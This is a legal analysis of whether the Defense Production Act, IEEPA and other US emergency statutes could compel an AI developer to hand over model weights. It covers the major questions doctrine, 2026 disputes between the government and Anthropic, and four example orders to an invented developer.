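# Major Questions, Loper Bright and Emergency Government Demands for AI Model Weights

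## What a government demand for model weights would be, and what a court would decide

A weight demand is a binding government order requiring an AI developer to hand over a copy of its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. No US administration has publicly issued one. An administration that wanted to would probably use an emergency statute that Congress wrote long before such models existed. The two most likely are the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the President direct private industry for national defense, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which gives the President economic powers against foreign threats.

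Courts have become less willing to accept the executive's view of what an old law allows. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency may claim a power of vast economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop accepting an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute merely because that reading was reasonable. In February 2026, it struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under IEEPA. None of these cases involved AI, but each concerned how much power a decades-old statute gave the executive, and a demand for model weights would raise the same question.

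### Weights, access and copies

Training adjusts a model's numbers step by step until its outputs come close to what the developer wants, and the developer then saves the numbers. Insurance Journal (2026) described the result as "a valuable file of numbers". The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the entire working model consists of that file and the model's architecture, which is the design that fixes how the numbers combine.

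Most customers never receive a model's weights. They send prompts over the internet to a hosted model and get answers back, while the weights stay on machines that the developer owns or rents. The developer can therefore refuse a request, watch for misuse or shut the model off entirely. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, exercised this control in June 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered it to block all foreign nationals from accessing two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by cutting off all customers, and it restored both models after the department lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

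A developer that delivers a copy gives up this control. Anthropic's military work is close to an example. Once the company supplies a model to the Defense Department or one of its main contractors, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" that model, in the words of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's suit against the department. Anthropic also cannot see the military's prompts, and its ban on certain uses was only contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. These deployments run through partner platforms under agreed terms, so they are not quite the same as giving officials a file they can open and change as they please. A demand for weights would remove even the contract, unless the order itself contained limits.

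Whoever holds the weights can also alter them, for instance by training the model further until it stops refusing certain requests. The holder can also copy them easily while leaving the original file intact, so returning or deleting one copy is little evidence that no others exist. Even if a judge ordered officials to delete every copy and they obeyed in good faith, nobody could check every drive and backup. In July 2026, the law firm Paul, Weiss made a related point about the government's own attempt to pull models back from the public, saying that action after release will not always succeed, particularly once outsiders know the weights. A developer trying to retrieve its weights from the government would face the same problem.

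A government copy of the weights would also give thieves a second target. U.S. officials already worry that adversaries will steal weights from the companies, Insurance Journal reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

### The threat of February 2026

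The closest the government has publicly come to demanding model weights is an ultimatum to Anthropic. In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) told the company to drop its limits on military use of Claude and accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

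On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems, and would stop it from working with the government or government contractors. Hegseth warned that the department might instead invoke the DPA to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic's head of policy, who attended the meeting, gave this account under oath, and the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed.

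The threat concerned terms of use. Hegseth wanted the military to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and nothing in the account of the meeting concerns possession of the weights. The Associated Press's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) described a broader possibility, in which a DPA order might have made Anthropic remove ethical restrictions from its contract or adapt the model to work without built-in safety limits. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the AP that either step would be unprecedented under the act. Neither would have required Anthropic to hand over the weights.

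The government then dropped its threat to use the DPA. Amodei publicly refused the terms on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Neither invoked the DPA, though Trump threatened, without naming a statute, to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic was unhelpful while agencies phased out its products. The two threats had always been hard to reconcile, because a DPA order presupposes that the country needs a company's product, while a supply chain designation presupposes that the product is dangerous.

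No government demand for model weights had become public by early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's list of the main federal actions toward Anthropic up to mid-October includes the ban on agency use, designations under two statutes and the June export restrictions. None of them required the company to deliver a model. The second Trump administration has used the DPA to raise mineral and energy production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October on DPA money for a natural gas pipeline.

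Since February, the government has sought early access to AI developers' models, mostly by agreement. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary framework. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing. Critics doubt that participation is truly voluntary. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), pointed out that OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request two weeks after the export order against Anthropic. This is good evidence of government pressure over releases, but it doesn't show that officials asked for the weights.

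The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, comes closer. It directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without federal approval. The memorandum does not mention weights, but holding a copy of them would be one of the surest ways for the government to reach that goal, and "other means" could be read to include obtaining one. The memorandum also requires agencies to act consistently with existing law, so the power to use those other means must come from another legal source.

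A secret demand is harder to rule out. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex, and as of October the administration had still not published its framework for early access (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department does not publish letters like the one it sent Anthropic in June. The public could read that letter only because Bloomberg obtained it. The threats have also continued. In October, the Pentagon official Emil Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

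### Four example orders

Whether an order is lawful depends heavily on what it demands. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, made this point the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. He separated priority service from new contract terms, and both from forced retraining and from the reporting duties that the Biden administration had imposed. A demand for the weights themselves belongs on the same scale. Take an invented developer, Larkfield, which sells access to a hosted model called Wren. The government could send it any of these:

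- Access order: "Larkfield shall process the Defense Department's requests to Wren ahead of those of all other customers, beginning Monday."
- Copy order: "Larkfield shall deliver the complete weights of Wren to a Defense Department data center by 5 p.m. on Friday."
- Retraining order: "Larkfield shall retrain Wren within 60 days so that it no longer refuses to select targets for autonomous weapons."
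- Information order: "Larkfield shall report where it stores Wren's weights and who can reach them, and shall let federal inspectors examine the weights on its premises."

The access order is the most ordinary of these. The government would get something Larkfield already sells, only sooner, and it regularly uses the DPA this way, including for software, as Rozenshtein notes. Hegseth threatened what amounted to an access order with the added condition that the developer's usage policy would no longer apply.

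The information order also has a precedent. In 2023 President Biden used the DPA's information-gathering powers to make AI companies report on training, safety tests and model weights, and Trump revoked that order on returning to office. Inspection goes further than reporting, and if an inspector leaves with the file, the information order has become a copy order.

The government's retraining order would require Larkfield to build a model that does not yet exist, against its own judgment of what is safe.

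The copy order is harder to classify. The government would say that the file already exists and that Larkfield has nothing to make. Larkfield would answer that it sells Wren's output and has never offered the weights to anyone. The February dispute involved a similar disagreement. On Rozenshtein's analysis, the government could describe an unrestricted Claude as the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could describe it as a product it did not sell. In practice, the copy order would also give the government most of what it would get from the other orders. With the weights and enough computing power, officials would not need a place in Larkfield's queue, could inspect the model whenever they liked, and could attempt the retraining themselves.

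### The question for the court

If Larkfield received the copy order and sued, a judge would first have to decide whether Congress gave the official who signed the order the power to issue it. The executive branch can compel a private company only with authority from a statute or the Constitution, even if what it demands would be useful to the military. An article in Just Security applied this rule to Executive Order 14409 and concluded that a mandatory permit scheme for AI models would need an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block a scheme without plausible statutory backing.

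The FBI ran into the same difficulty in 2015 and 2016, when it tried to use the All Writs Act to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The Act is an old statute that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused because the government was asking the court for an authority Congress had chosen not to confer. Larkfield could not simply rely on that ruling. As Rozenshtein observes, the DPA expressly grants powers of compulsion, which the All Writs Act did not, so the government would have a stronger initial position. The dispute would be about how far those powers extend.

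This question is separate from whether the order is a good idea. A judge might think it prudent for the government to hold a copy of Wren in case Larkfield failed or fell under foreign influence, and still rule that no statute allows officials to take one. The reverse holds as well, and a foolish order can be within the law. Critics of the administration make use of the same distinction. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate on security grounds, yet it objects that the President took control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress. (Judges can demand that an agency give adequate reasons for its decision, but that is a check on the reasoning and does not let them choose the policy.)

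Even if Congress had plainly authorized a retraining order, Larkfield could still argue that the First Amendment bars the government from making it build a model that expresses values it rejects. Rozenshtein calls that question unsettled. Larkfield might respond to a copy order by claiming compensation under the Fifth Amendment for the taking of its property. A company can win on some grounds and lose on others, as Anthropic did when the Northern District of California ruled on the Pentagon's measures in August 2026. The court decided the free speech, due process and statutory claims separately. Anthropic won all of those but lost a further claim that the President had acted outside his powers.

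### From statute to order, and from court to court

Congress passes a statute, an agency fills in the details with general rules called regulations, and an official issues an order to a particular company. The regulations must stay within the statute, and the order must stay within the regulations. In the June episode, the statute was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the regulations were the Export Administration Regulations, and the order was Commerce's letter to Anthropic.

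The Harvard Law Review essay found the letter hard to reconcile with the regulations governing it. The regulation the letter cited covers military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals everywhere. For foreign nationals inside the United States, the regulations restrict the "release" of technology, and a person who types prompts into a hosted model never receives the technology. Access to the weights probably would count as a release, according to the essay. The difference between using a model and holding a copy therefore already matters, at least in export law. A company sued over the letter on June 23, and Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later.

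Executive orders and presidential memoranda are at the bottom of this chain, even though the President signs them, unless the President is using a power that comes directly from the Constitution. The President can use them to direct how officials use the powers Congress has granted, but not to add to those powers.

Larkfield's suit could pass through three levels of federal courts. Most cases begin in a district court, where a single judge takes evidence and can issue the first emergency orders. The losing side can appeal to one of thirteen courts of appeals, which normally sit in panels of three and mainly review questions of law. The Supreme Court chooses most of the cases it hears, and its reading of a federal statute binds every other court. Congress has sent challenges to some kinds of government action directly to the courts of appeals. Anthropic challenged one of its two supply chain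 designations in the district court in California and the other in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. It won the first case in August 2026 and lost the second in September.

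## What the emergency statutes say about handing over weights

No emergency statute mentions model weights, so the government would have to base an order for a copy of the weights on language that Congress wrote for metals, factories and foreign bank accounts. Its best argument rests on one clause of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities". Other parts of the act give firmer support to orders for access or information. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is also broad, but it mostly covers property in which a foreigner has an interest, and an American developer's weights usually don't qualify.

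### Priority and compelled acceptance

Congress passed the DPA in 1950, in the first months of the Korean War. Its main powers of compulsion are in section 101 of Title I (50 U.S.C. § 4511), and the President can use them without declaring an emergency. Under clause (1) of subsection (a), the President may require companies to perform defense contracts before any others. To secure that priority, the President may also make a company accept such a contract, if the President finds the company capable of performing it. Clause (2) is the allocation authority.

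The access order fits clause (1) well. Larkfield has limited computing capacity, so serving the Defense Department first means other customers wait. The Commerce Department runs a rating system for this purpose. An order rated DO goes ahead of all unrated orders, and one rated DX goes ahead of those rated DO.

The copy order fits clause (1) badly. Sending Wren's weights to a military data center would take some staff time and network capacity, but it would hardly compete with any customer's order, so there is little for it to take priority over. Rozenshtein groups compelled acceptance with allocation because both go much further than letting the government have its orders filled first. That describes their effects fairly, but in the text compelled acceptance belongs to the priority clause and exists "for the purpose of assuring such priority". Larkfield would argue that the government therefore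 cannot use it to create a contract that competes with no other order. The government would answer that a delivery due on Friday always comes ahead of whatever else the staff would have done that week. That answer would justify almost any command to any company, which is a reason to doubt it.

An allocation order covering weights would have to come from Commerce or the President, unless the President first changed how the Title I powers are divided. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, explain that a 2012 executive order divides these powers among six agencies. The Defense Department received the powers over water resources, and Commerce received those over everything the order did not assign elsewhere. The Defense Department routinely places rated orders, but it does so under authority that Commerce delegates to it.

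### Whether copying a file is allocation

Clause (2) lets the President allocate "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as the President thinks necessary or appropriate for national defense. The law professor Dan Farber sees "fairly heavy-handed economic control by the government" in the act (*Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, 2026). The grant is very broad, but the President still needs something to allocate, and the action taken must count as allocating it.

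The government should win the argument over "materials". The DPA's definition includes commodities, articles, components, products and items of supply, along with technical information ancillary to their use. A judge could fairly easily call a finished model a product. Larkfield could point out that the definition begins with minerals and metals, and that it treats information as something that accompanies a physical thing, like a machine's manual. But the definition only gives examples of what the term includes, and the government already uses rated orders for software. "Services" is also broad, covering any effort needed for the delivery or use of a critical technology item, so the government could call sending the file a service if a court refused to call the file a material.

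"Allocate" is harder for the government to rely on, because it ordinarily means dividing up a limited supply. During the Korean War, officials rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers, and metal used for aircraft could not be used for saucepans. Commerce's regulations reflect this ordinary meaning. They describe allocation as control over the distribution of materials, services or facilities, and reserve it for when rated orders cannot secure enough for national defense or when using them would badly disrupt the civilian economy for a long time. Copies of a file cannot run short in that sense, because a second copy of Wren takes nothing from Larkfield's customers.

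The government can reply that Wren is scarce because Larkfield refuses to let anyone else have it, and that the cause of a shortage may not matter to a military planner. The same regulations also let Commerce issue a "directive", which can require a company to take or refrain from particular actions. That language would cover almost anything on its own, but when read with its examples, such as diverting a material from one use to another, it still presupposes a supply in which giving more to one user leaves less for another.

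Under section 4511(b), the President may not control the general distribution of a material in the marketplace without finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The President must also find that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without dislocating the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. An order for one copy from one company does not control general distribution, so the government probably would not need these findings. It would need them if it ordered every leading developer to hand over its weights and stop serving the public. Even where the findings are not required, Larkfield would cite the provision as evidence that Congress had in mind goods that can run out.

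The President could try to use the words "upon such conditions" to obtain weights indirectly, by allocating advanced chips only to developers that deposit a copy of their weights with the government. Bullock and colleagues describe a similar scheme, in which Commerce would allocate chips to companies that meet licensing requirements. They call it an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I and think it unlikely. This approach would avoid the problem with "allocate", because advanced chips are scarce in the ordinary sense. Larkfield would then have to attack the condition, arguing that depositing weights has little to do with distributing chips.

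A court would have little past practice to guide it. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces who now teaches law, found that presidents had barely used the allocation authority since the Korean War. Rozenshtein quotes Baker describing it as the kind of language that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". According to Bullock and colleagues, Baker also suggests that presidents held back because a power written so broadly invites accusations of overreach.

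Rozenshtein and Bullock's group disagree about whether the government used its allocation authority during the pandemic. Rozenshtein writes that the Trump and Biden administrations both used it to redirect medical supplies, while Bullock and colleagues write that nobody had used it since the Cold War and that Biden never invoked it. Rozenshtein is closer to the record. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) relied on the authority to stop exports of certain masks, respirators and gloves, and the government report that Bullock and colleagues cite for their Cold War claim covers 2019, before the pandemic began. The episode gives the government only limited support for demanding weights, because FEMA was keeping scarce goods in the country and did not make any manufacturer hand over the designs or machinery behind them.

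### A product that Larkfield does not sell

Even if a court accepted that weights are a material, Larkfield would still argue that the government is ordering something the company doesn't sell. Federal agencies, including FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security, have taken the view that the DPA can force companies to accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make. Baker thinks the text does not go that far, and that if Congress wanted such a power "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

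Commerce's regulations partly support Baker. Under 15 C.F.R. § 700.13, a company must generally accept a rated order, but paragraph (c) lists grounds on which it may refuse. Three of them could help Larkfield:

- The buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- The item is one that the company produces only for its own use, and the company has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

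The own-use ground fits Wren's weights closely. Larkfield made them to run its own service and has never delivered them to a customer, much as a printing firm sells books but keeps its press. The government would reply that the weights are a component of something Larkfield sells every day, and the DPA's definition of materials includes components. On the wording of the regulation, Larkfield has the better argument, because supplying a machine's output is different from supplying the machine.

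The answer could depend on the developer's business. A developer that had licensed its weights to a bank last year could not claim that it had filled no orders, and the regulation would require it to accept rated orders up to the quantity it had sold. A developer that installs models on the systems of cloud companies or defense contractors would also struggle to make that claim, because the government could cite those installations as deliveries. The government would have no reason to order weights that anyone could already download for free.

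None of these grounds is secure, because they apply only "unless" Commerce directs otherwise. Bullock and colleagues add that the limits come from an agency's regulations and do not bind the President, who could use the statute directly to require acceptance. The statutory test is whether the President finds a company "capable" of performing, and Larkfield is plainly capable of copying a file. The case would then depend on Baker's objection that Congress never clearly authorized orders for products outside a company's normal business.

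The same argument affects the access order if the government adds a condition that Larkfield's usage policy will not apply. Larkfield could refuse on the ground that the policy is one of its regularly established terms, and the government could respond by citing the allocation authority's language about conditions. Rozenshtein cites Charlie Bullock, the lead author of the 2024 study, who observed that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk" in the equivalent dispute over Claude. Rozenshtein himself thought the breadth of the allocation language arguably favored the government. That seems right for a change of terms, because hosted computing capacity can be allocated and the condition concerns how the government will use it. The government doesn't have the same advantage with the copy order, because there the dispute is over whether the order allocates anything at all.

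The retraining order is the hardest to describe as a demand for an existing product, since Larkfield would have to build the model. The government's one textual argument, which Rozenshtein identifies, is that the definition of services includes efforts needed for the "development" of a critical technology item, and retraining is development. But that definition only covers what the President may prioritize or allocate, not whether the President may make a company perform a service it has never offered. The regulations also require a company to reject a rated order that it cannot fill by the required date and to offer the earliest date it can meet. Retraining does not always produce the intended behavior, so Larkfield might be unable to promise the result within 60 days.

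### The requisition power that Congress let lapse

Title II of the DPA of 1950 expressly authorized the President to requisition equipment, supplies, materials and facilities for national defense. The President first had to determine that the need was immediate, that no other source would do, and that the government had exhausted every other means of obtaining the property on fair terms. The government then had to pay just compensation. Congress let the title lapse in 1953. Of the Act's seven original titles, only I, III and VII survive. Title III funds loans, purchases and subsidies for industry but does not authorize the government to compel anyone.

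Larkfield would argue from this history that the power to "allocate" does not let the President take a company's property for the government's own use. Congress wrote Titles I and II in the same act. If "allocate" had already included that power, Title II would have been unnecessary, and officials could have avoided its conditions by calling every requisition an allocation. Larkfield would add that the requisition power has since expired, and the government should not recover it by reading it into Title I.

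The Supreme Court considered such provisions in 1952, after President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Court ruled against Truman, observing that both the DPA and the Selective Service Act authorized the taking of property, but that the government admitted it had not met the conditions in either.

The government would have some good answers. Larkfield would keep its original file, whereas a requisition takes the thing away from its owner. The loss of one power also doesn't shrink another that Congress kept, and Title I has always let officials steer goods toward military buyers against a seller's wishes. These answers are strongest if the copy order is a purchase, with a price and contract terms. The example order has neither and only commands delivery by Friday. The history of Title II has more force against a copy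 order that looks like a seizure without payment. A paid order would raise a budget problem, because the stopgap law that funds the government until December 11, 2026 bars the Defense Department from starting projects that had no funding in fiscal 2026.

### Information powers and Executive Order 14110

Title VII supports the information order. Section 705 (50 U.S.C. § 4555) lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports and records, and inspect a person's premises and property. The information must be necessary or appropriate for administering the DPA, including for studies of whether industry can support national defense. Officials must first define the scope of the inquiry and make sure no federal agency already holds adequate data.

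Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, relied on the DPA to have Commerce collect continuing reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful general-purpose models. The companies had to report how they trained the models and secured the training, who owned and possessed the weights and how they protected them, and how the models performed when testers tried to make them misbehave. The order did not identify which DPA provision it relied on. Bullock and colleagues infer that it was section 705 from Commerce's statements and from the order's language, which closely follows the statute. By late January 2024, Commerce said it was requiring companies to report. No court had ruled on the order when President Trump revoked it.

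Republican officials and some industry groups objected to the order, arguing that the DPA concerns production and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues find both objections legally dubious because section 705 does not require an emergency and safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product. They also cite a 2018 Commerce study of the supply chain for the C-17 military aircraft, which devoted more than ten pages to spending on physical and cyber security. They concede that the order was unusual. It required continuing reports from AI developers, which went well beyond the one-off industry surveys for which Commerce had mostly used section 705. Commerce had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. President George H. W. Bush had warned in 1992 that peacetime use of the power to collect industrial data could intrude on business owners and workers.

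The first half of Larkfield's information order, on where it stores the weights and who can access them, therefore has a close precedent. The statute's coverage of property inspections supports the inspection half, but Biden's order did not extend to inspections.

An official might demand the whole file on the theory that weights are numbers, numbers are information, and the statute lets the President "obtain" information. The rest of the section points against this reading because it deals with reports, records, inspections and sworn testimony, which help officials learn about a company. A complete copy of Wren would help them learn something about Larkfield, but its main value would be that the government could run it. The government could avoid some of the difficulty by keeping its copy on an isolated machine, using it only for tests and deleting it afterwards, but it would still have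 to explain why inspectors could not run the same tests at Larkfield.

### Whether the DPA is still in force

All of this depends on the Defense Production Act, which expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group, but it missed the deadline in October 1990 and October 2025. The 2025 lapse ended in November, when a new law moved the expiry date to January 30, 2026. The annual defense act then moved it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

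Congress extended the act by ten weeks before that date. Section 2004 of the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, reprinted in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the act's expiration from September 30 to December 11, 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the Senate passed the bill 90–6 on August 8 and the House passed it 370–48 on September 1. It became law on September 2.

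The new date coincides with a deadline for funding the government. Congress had not yet met that deadline on December 6, according to KFBK News Radio's *Congress Faces Gov't Shutdown Deadline On Dec 11th* (2026). Trapnell (2026) wrote in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that lawmakers expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. A stopgap would keep the DPA from expiring only if it included its own clause changing the date, as the September law did.

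If the DPA lapsed, the government would lose Title I and with it the main basis for the access, copy and retraining orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions that never expire. They cover limits on wage and price controls, protection for companies that comply with DPA orders, voluntary agreements among companies, and review of foreign investment. None would support a copy order. It is less clear whether section 705 would survive a lapse. By its own terms it continues for two years after the act ends, but Congress did not list it among the provisions exempt from the expiry date, so a company could contest an information order it received during a lapse.

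Congress might also change the powers. In April, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 to approve a longer-term renewal, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (Levin, 2026). A separate draft bill, printed in a House hearing record, would require the President to declare a national emergency before using certain Title I powers. That would add a step before the government could order a company to hand over a copy of its weights, but it would not settle whether "allocate" covers such an order.

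### IEEPA and the missing foreign interest

IEEPA requires the President to declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and the President may use the act's powers only to deal with that threat. An administration could probably meet the emergency requirement by citing foreign efforts to steal or outpace American AI, since courts rarely second-guess such declarations.

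Under 50 U.S.C. § 1702, the President may "investigate, regulate, direct and compel" or prohibit a long list of dealings in property, including its use and transfer. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that this language does not authorize tariffs. The words "direct and compel", alongside "transfer", might seem to authorize an order to hand over a copy of a model's weights, and presidents have used the clause to make American companies hand things over. To end the Iran hostage crisis in 1981, the government ordered American banks to transfer Iranian assets they held, and the Supreme Court upheld those orders in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*.

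The property in that case belonged to Iran. The clause applies to "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest", and Larkfield's weights are an American company's property on American machines. The government would need to find a foreign interest somewhere. It has some room to look, because the Treasury's sanctions rules define an interest very broadly, to include indirect interests of any kind. But the likely candidates are poor:

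- Foreign customers have a contractual right to Wren's answers, which gives them no stake in the weights.
- Foreign shareholders own part of Larkfield. A shareholder does not normally own the company's assets, and Treasury itself generally treats a company's property as blocked only when sanctioned persons own at least half of the company.
- A foreign thief might hold a stolen copy. IEEPA could reach dealings in that copy, but this would not give the government a right to Larkfield's.

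The government's strongest case would involve a developer under foreign control, or one that had agreed to sell its weights to a foreign buyer. IEEPA could plainly let the President stop the sale. Compelling the developer to deliver the weights to the Pentagon would go further, and another clause of the statute makes that hard to justify. Since 2001, that clause has let the President confiscate property and transfer its ownership when the country is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked. It covers only the property of foreign persons, organizations or countries that planned, authorized, aided or engaged in the hostilities or attacks, so it would not reach an ordinary American developer even in a war. As with Title II of the DPA, Congress wrote an express power to take property and attached strict conditions to it. If "direct and compel" already allowed the government to take property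 permanently for itself, the clause would add little.

IEEPA also gives the President no authority to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films and CD-ROMs. Federal judges relied on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A developer might argue that weights are informational material too, though unlike a film, they perform tasks when a computer runs them. The argument would matter most against a ban on sending weights abroad, and would help little against the copy order, which would move a file between two buildings in the United States.

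IEEPA provides limited authority for the information order. The President may require reports and records about transactions that the statute covers. Executive Order 14110 relied on this power for proposed rules that would have required American cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained large models on their machines. Those customers provided the foreign link that the statute requires, which would be missing from a demand for reports on Larkfield's purely domestic storage.

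### Two wartime seizure clauses

Two older statutes let the government take control of equipment or factories. The first, section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606), applies after the President proclaims a war, a threat of war or, for some of its powers, another national emergency. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the "devices" it covers might include computers and servers, but they consider its use for AI oversight unlikely. The text is narrower. The emergency clause covers radio stations, and it covers devices that emit radio waves only if they could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles, so it is very unlikely to cover servers. A separate clause covers facilities for wire communication, but it requires a state or threat of war. Under either clause, the government may use or control the equipment and must pay just compensation. Officials in control of a data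 center would have access to Wren's weights, but authority to operate a communications network is a strange basis for keeping a copy of software stored on it.

The Selective Service Act (50 U.S.C. § 3816) is more relevant. The President may order articles or materials from a company whose plant can produce them, if Congress has authorized their procurement exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. If the company refuses, the President may take possession of the plant and operate it to fill the order, with fair compensation. The government could call the weights an article and Larkfield's data center a plant. It would still need to show that Congress had authorized it to buy the weights for the armed forces alone, and a general budget for military AI might not be enough. The remedy also fits poorly, because it lets the government run a plant to produce goods, and the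 weights already exist.

The access and information orders have a settled legal basis as long as the Defense Production Act remains in force, but the order to hand over a copy of the weights depends mainly on a contested reading of "allocate".

| Statute | Access order | Copy order | Retraining order | Information order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA Title I | Strong: ordinary use of the priority power. Contested if it also overrides the usage policy. | Contested: a copy uses up no supply, and Larkfield has never sold the weights. | Weak: "services" includes development, but the result looks like a new product. | Not needed: Title VII deals with information. |
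| DPA Title VII | None | Weak: the government would have to treat a working model as "information". | None | Strong for reports. Good for inspection on the premises. |
| IEEPA | Weak without a foreign interest in the property | Weak without a foreign interest. The confiscation clause excludes ordinary American developers. | Weak: the powers concern dealings in existing property. | Limited to transactions or property with a foreign link |
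| Communications Act, section 706 | Weak: control of communications equipment, after a proclamation | Weak: covers equipment, with compensation | None | None |
| Selective Service Act | Weak: covers articles and materials, and Larkfield sells a service | Weak: needs procurement that Congress authorized solely for military or nuclear weapons use | Weak: same limit, though a plant seizure at least concerns production | None |

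## The major questions doctrine and whether a weight order triggers it

The government might persuade a judge who reads the Defense Production Act in the ordinary way that delivering a copy of a file counts as allocating it. The major questions doctrine could defeat that argument. A court applying the doctrine first asks whether officials are claiming an extraordinary power, which depends on how new the power is, how far it would reach and how much it matters economically and politically. If the power is extraordinary, a merely plausible reading of the statute is not enough, and officials must point to "clear congressional authorization". Otherwise, the court reads the statute in the ordinary way.

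Larkfield would do well at the second step, because "allocate" does not clearly mean "hand over a copy". It would have more trouble at the first step.

### West Virginia v. EPA

The two steps come from the Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). The case concerned section 111(d) of the Clean Air Act, which covers pollution from existing plants that the act's other programs leave unregulated. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets an emissions limit, and the states apply it to particular plants. The limit must reflect the "best system of emission reduction" that the EPA considers proven, taking account of cost and energy needs. Until 2015, the EPA had always based its limits on measures that made individual plants run more cleanly, such as scrubbers.

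The Clean Power Plan of 2015 relied mainly on generation shifting, the EPA's term for moving electricity production from coal to natural gas, and from both to wind and solar. The agency projected that coal could supply 27% of the country's electricity by 2030, down from 38% in 2014. It then set limits so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them by installing equipment. An owner would have to run the plant less, invest in cleaner generation or buy emission allowances.

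The plan never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in 2016 and the first Trump administration repealed it in 2019, but an appeals court threw out the repeal in 2021. On June 30, 2022, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress had not given the EPA the power to set limits this way.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, found several signs that the power was extraordinary. The EPA claimed to have discovered it in a decades-old statute, in a gap-filling clause the agency had used only a handful of times since 1970. The power would also have changed the agency's job from making power plants cleaner to deciding how much coal the country should burn. The EPA had admitted in a budget request that this work required expertise it had not traditionally needed. Congress had also repeatedly declined to enact much the same scheme, a cap-and-trade program for carbon.

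The government had a partial precedent in a 2005 mercury rule, in which the EPA used section 111(d) to let plants trade allowances. Roberts answered that the agency had still calculated the mercury cap from equipment that plants could install. An earlier use of a clause therefore helps the government only if it was the same kind of use.

That left the word "system", which Roberts accepted could cover generation shifting by its dictionary definition. But he said it could also cover almost anything else, and that without context the word was "an empty vessel" and not close to clear authorization.

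### Evictions, vaccines and student loans

The Court has used the same signs against emergency measures, which are closer to a weight demand than a climate rule is.

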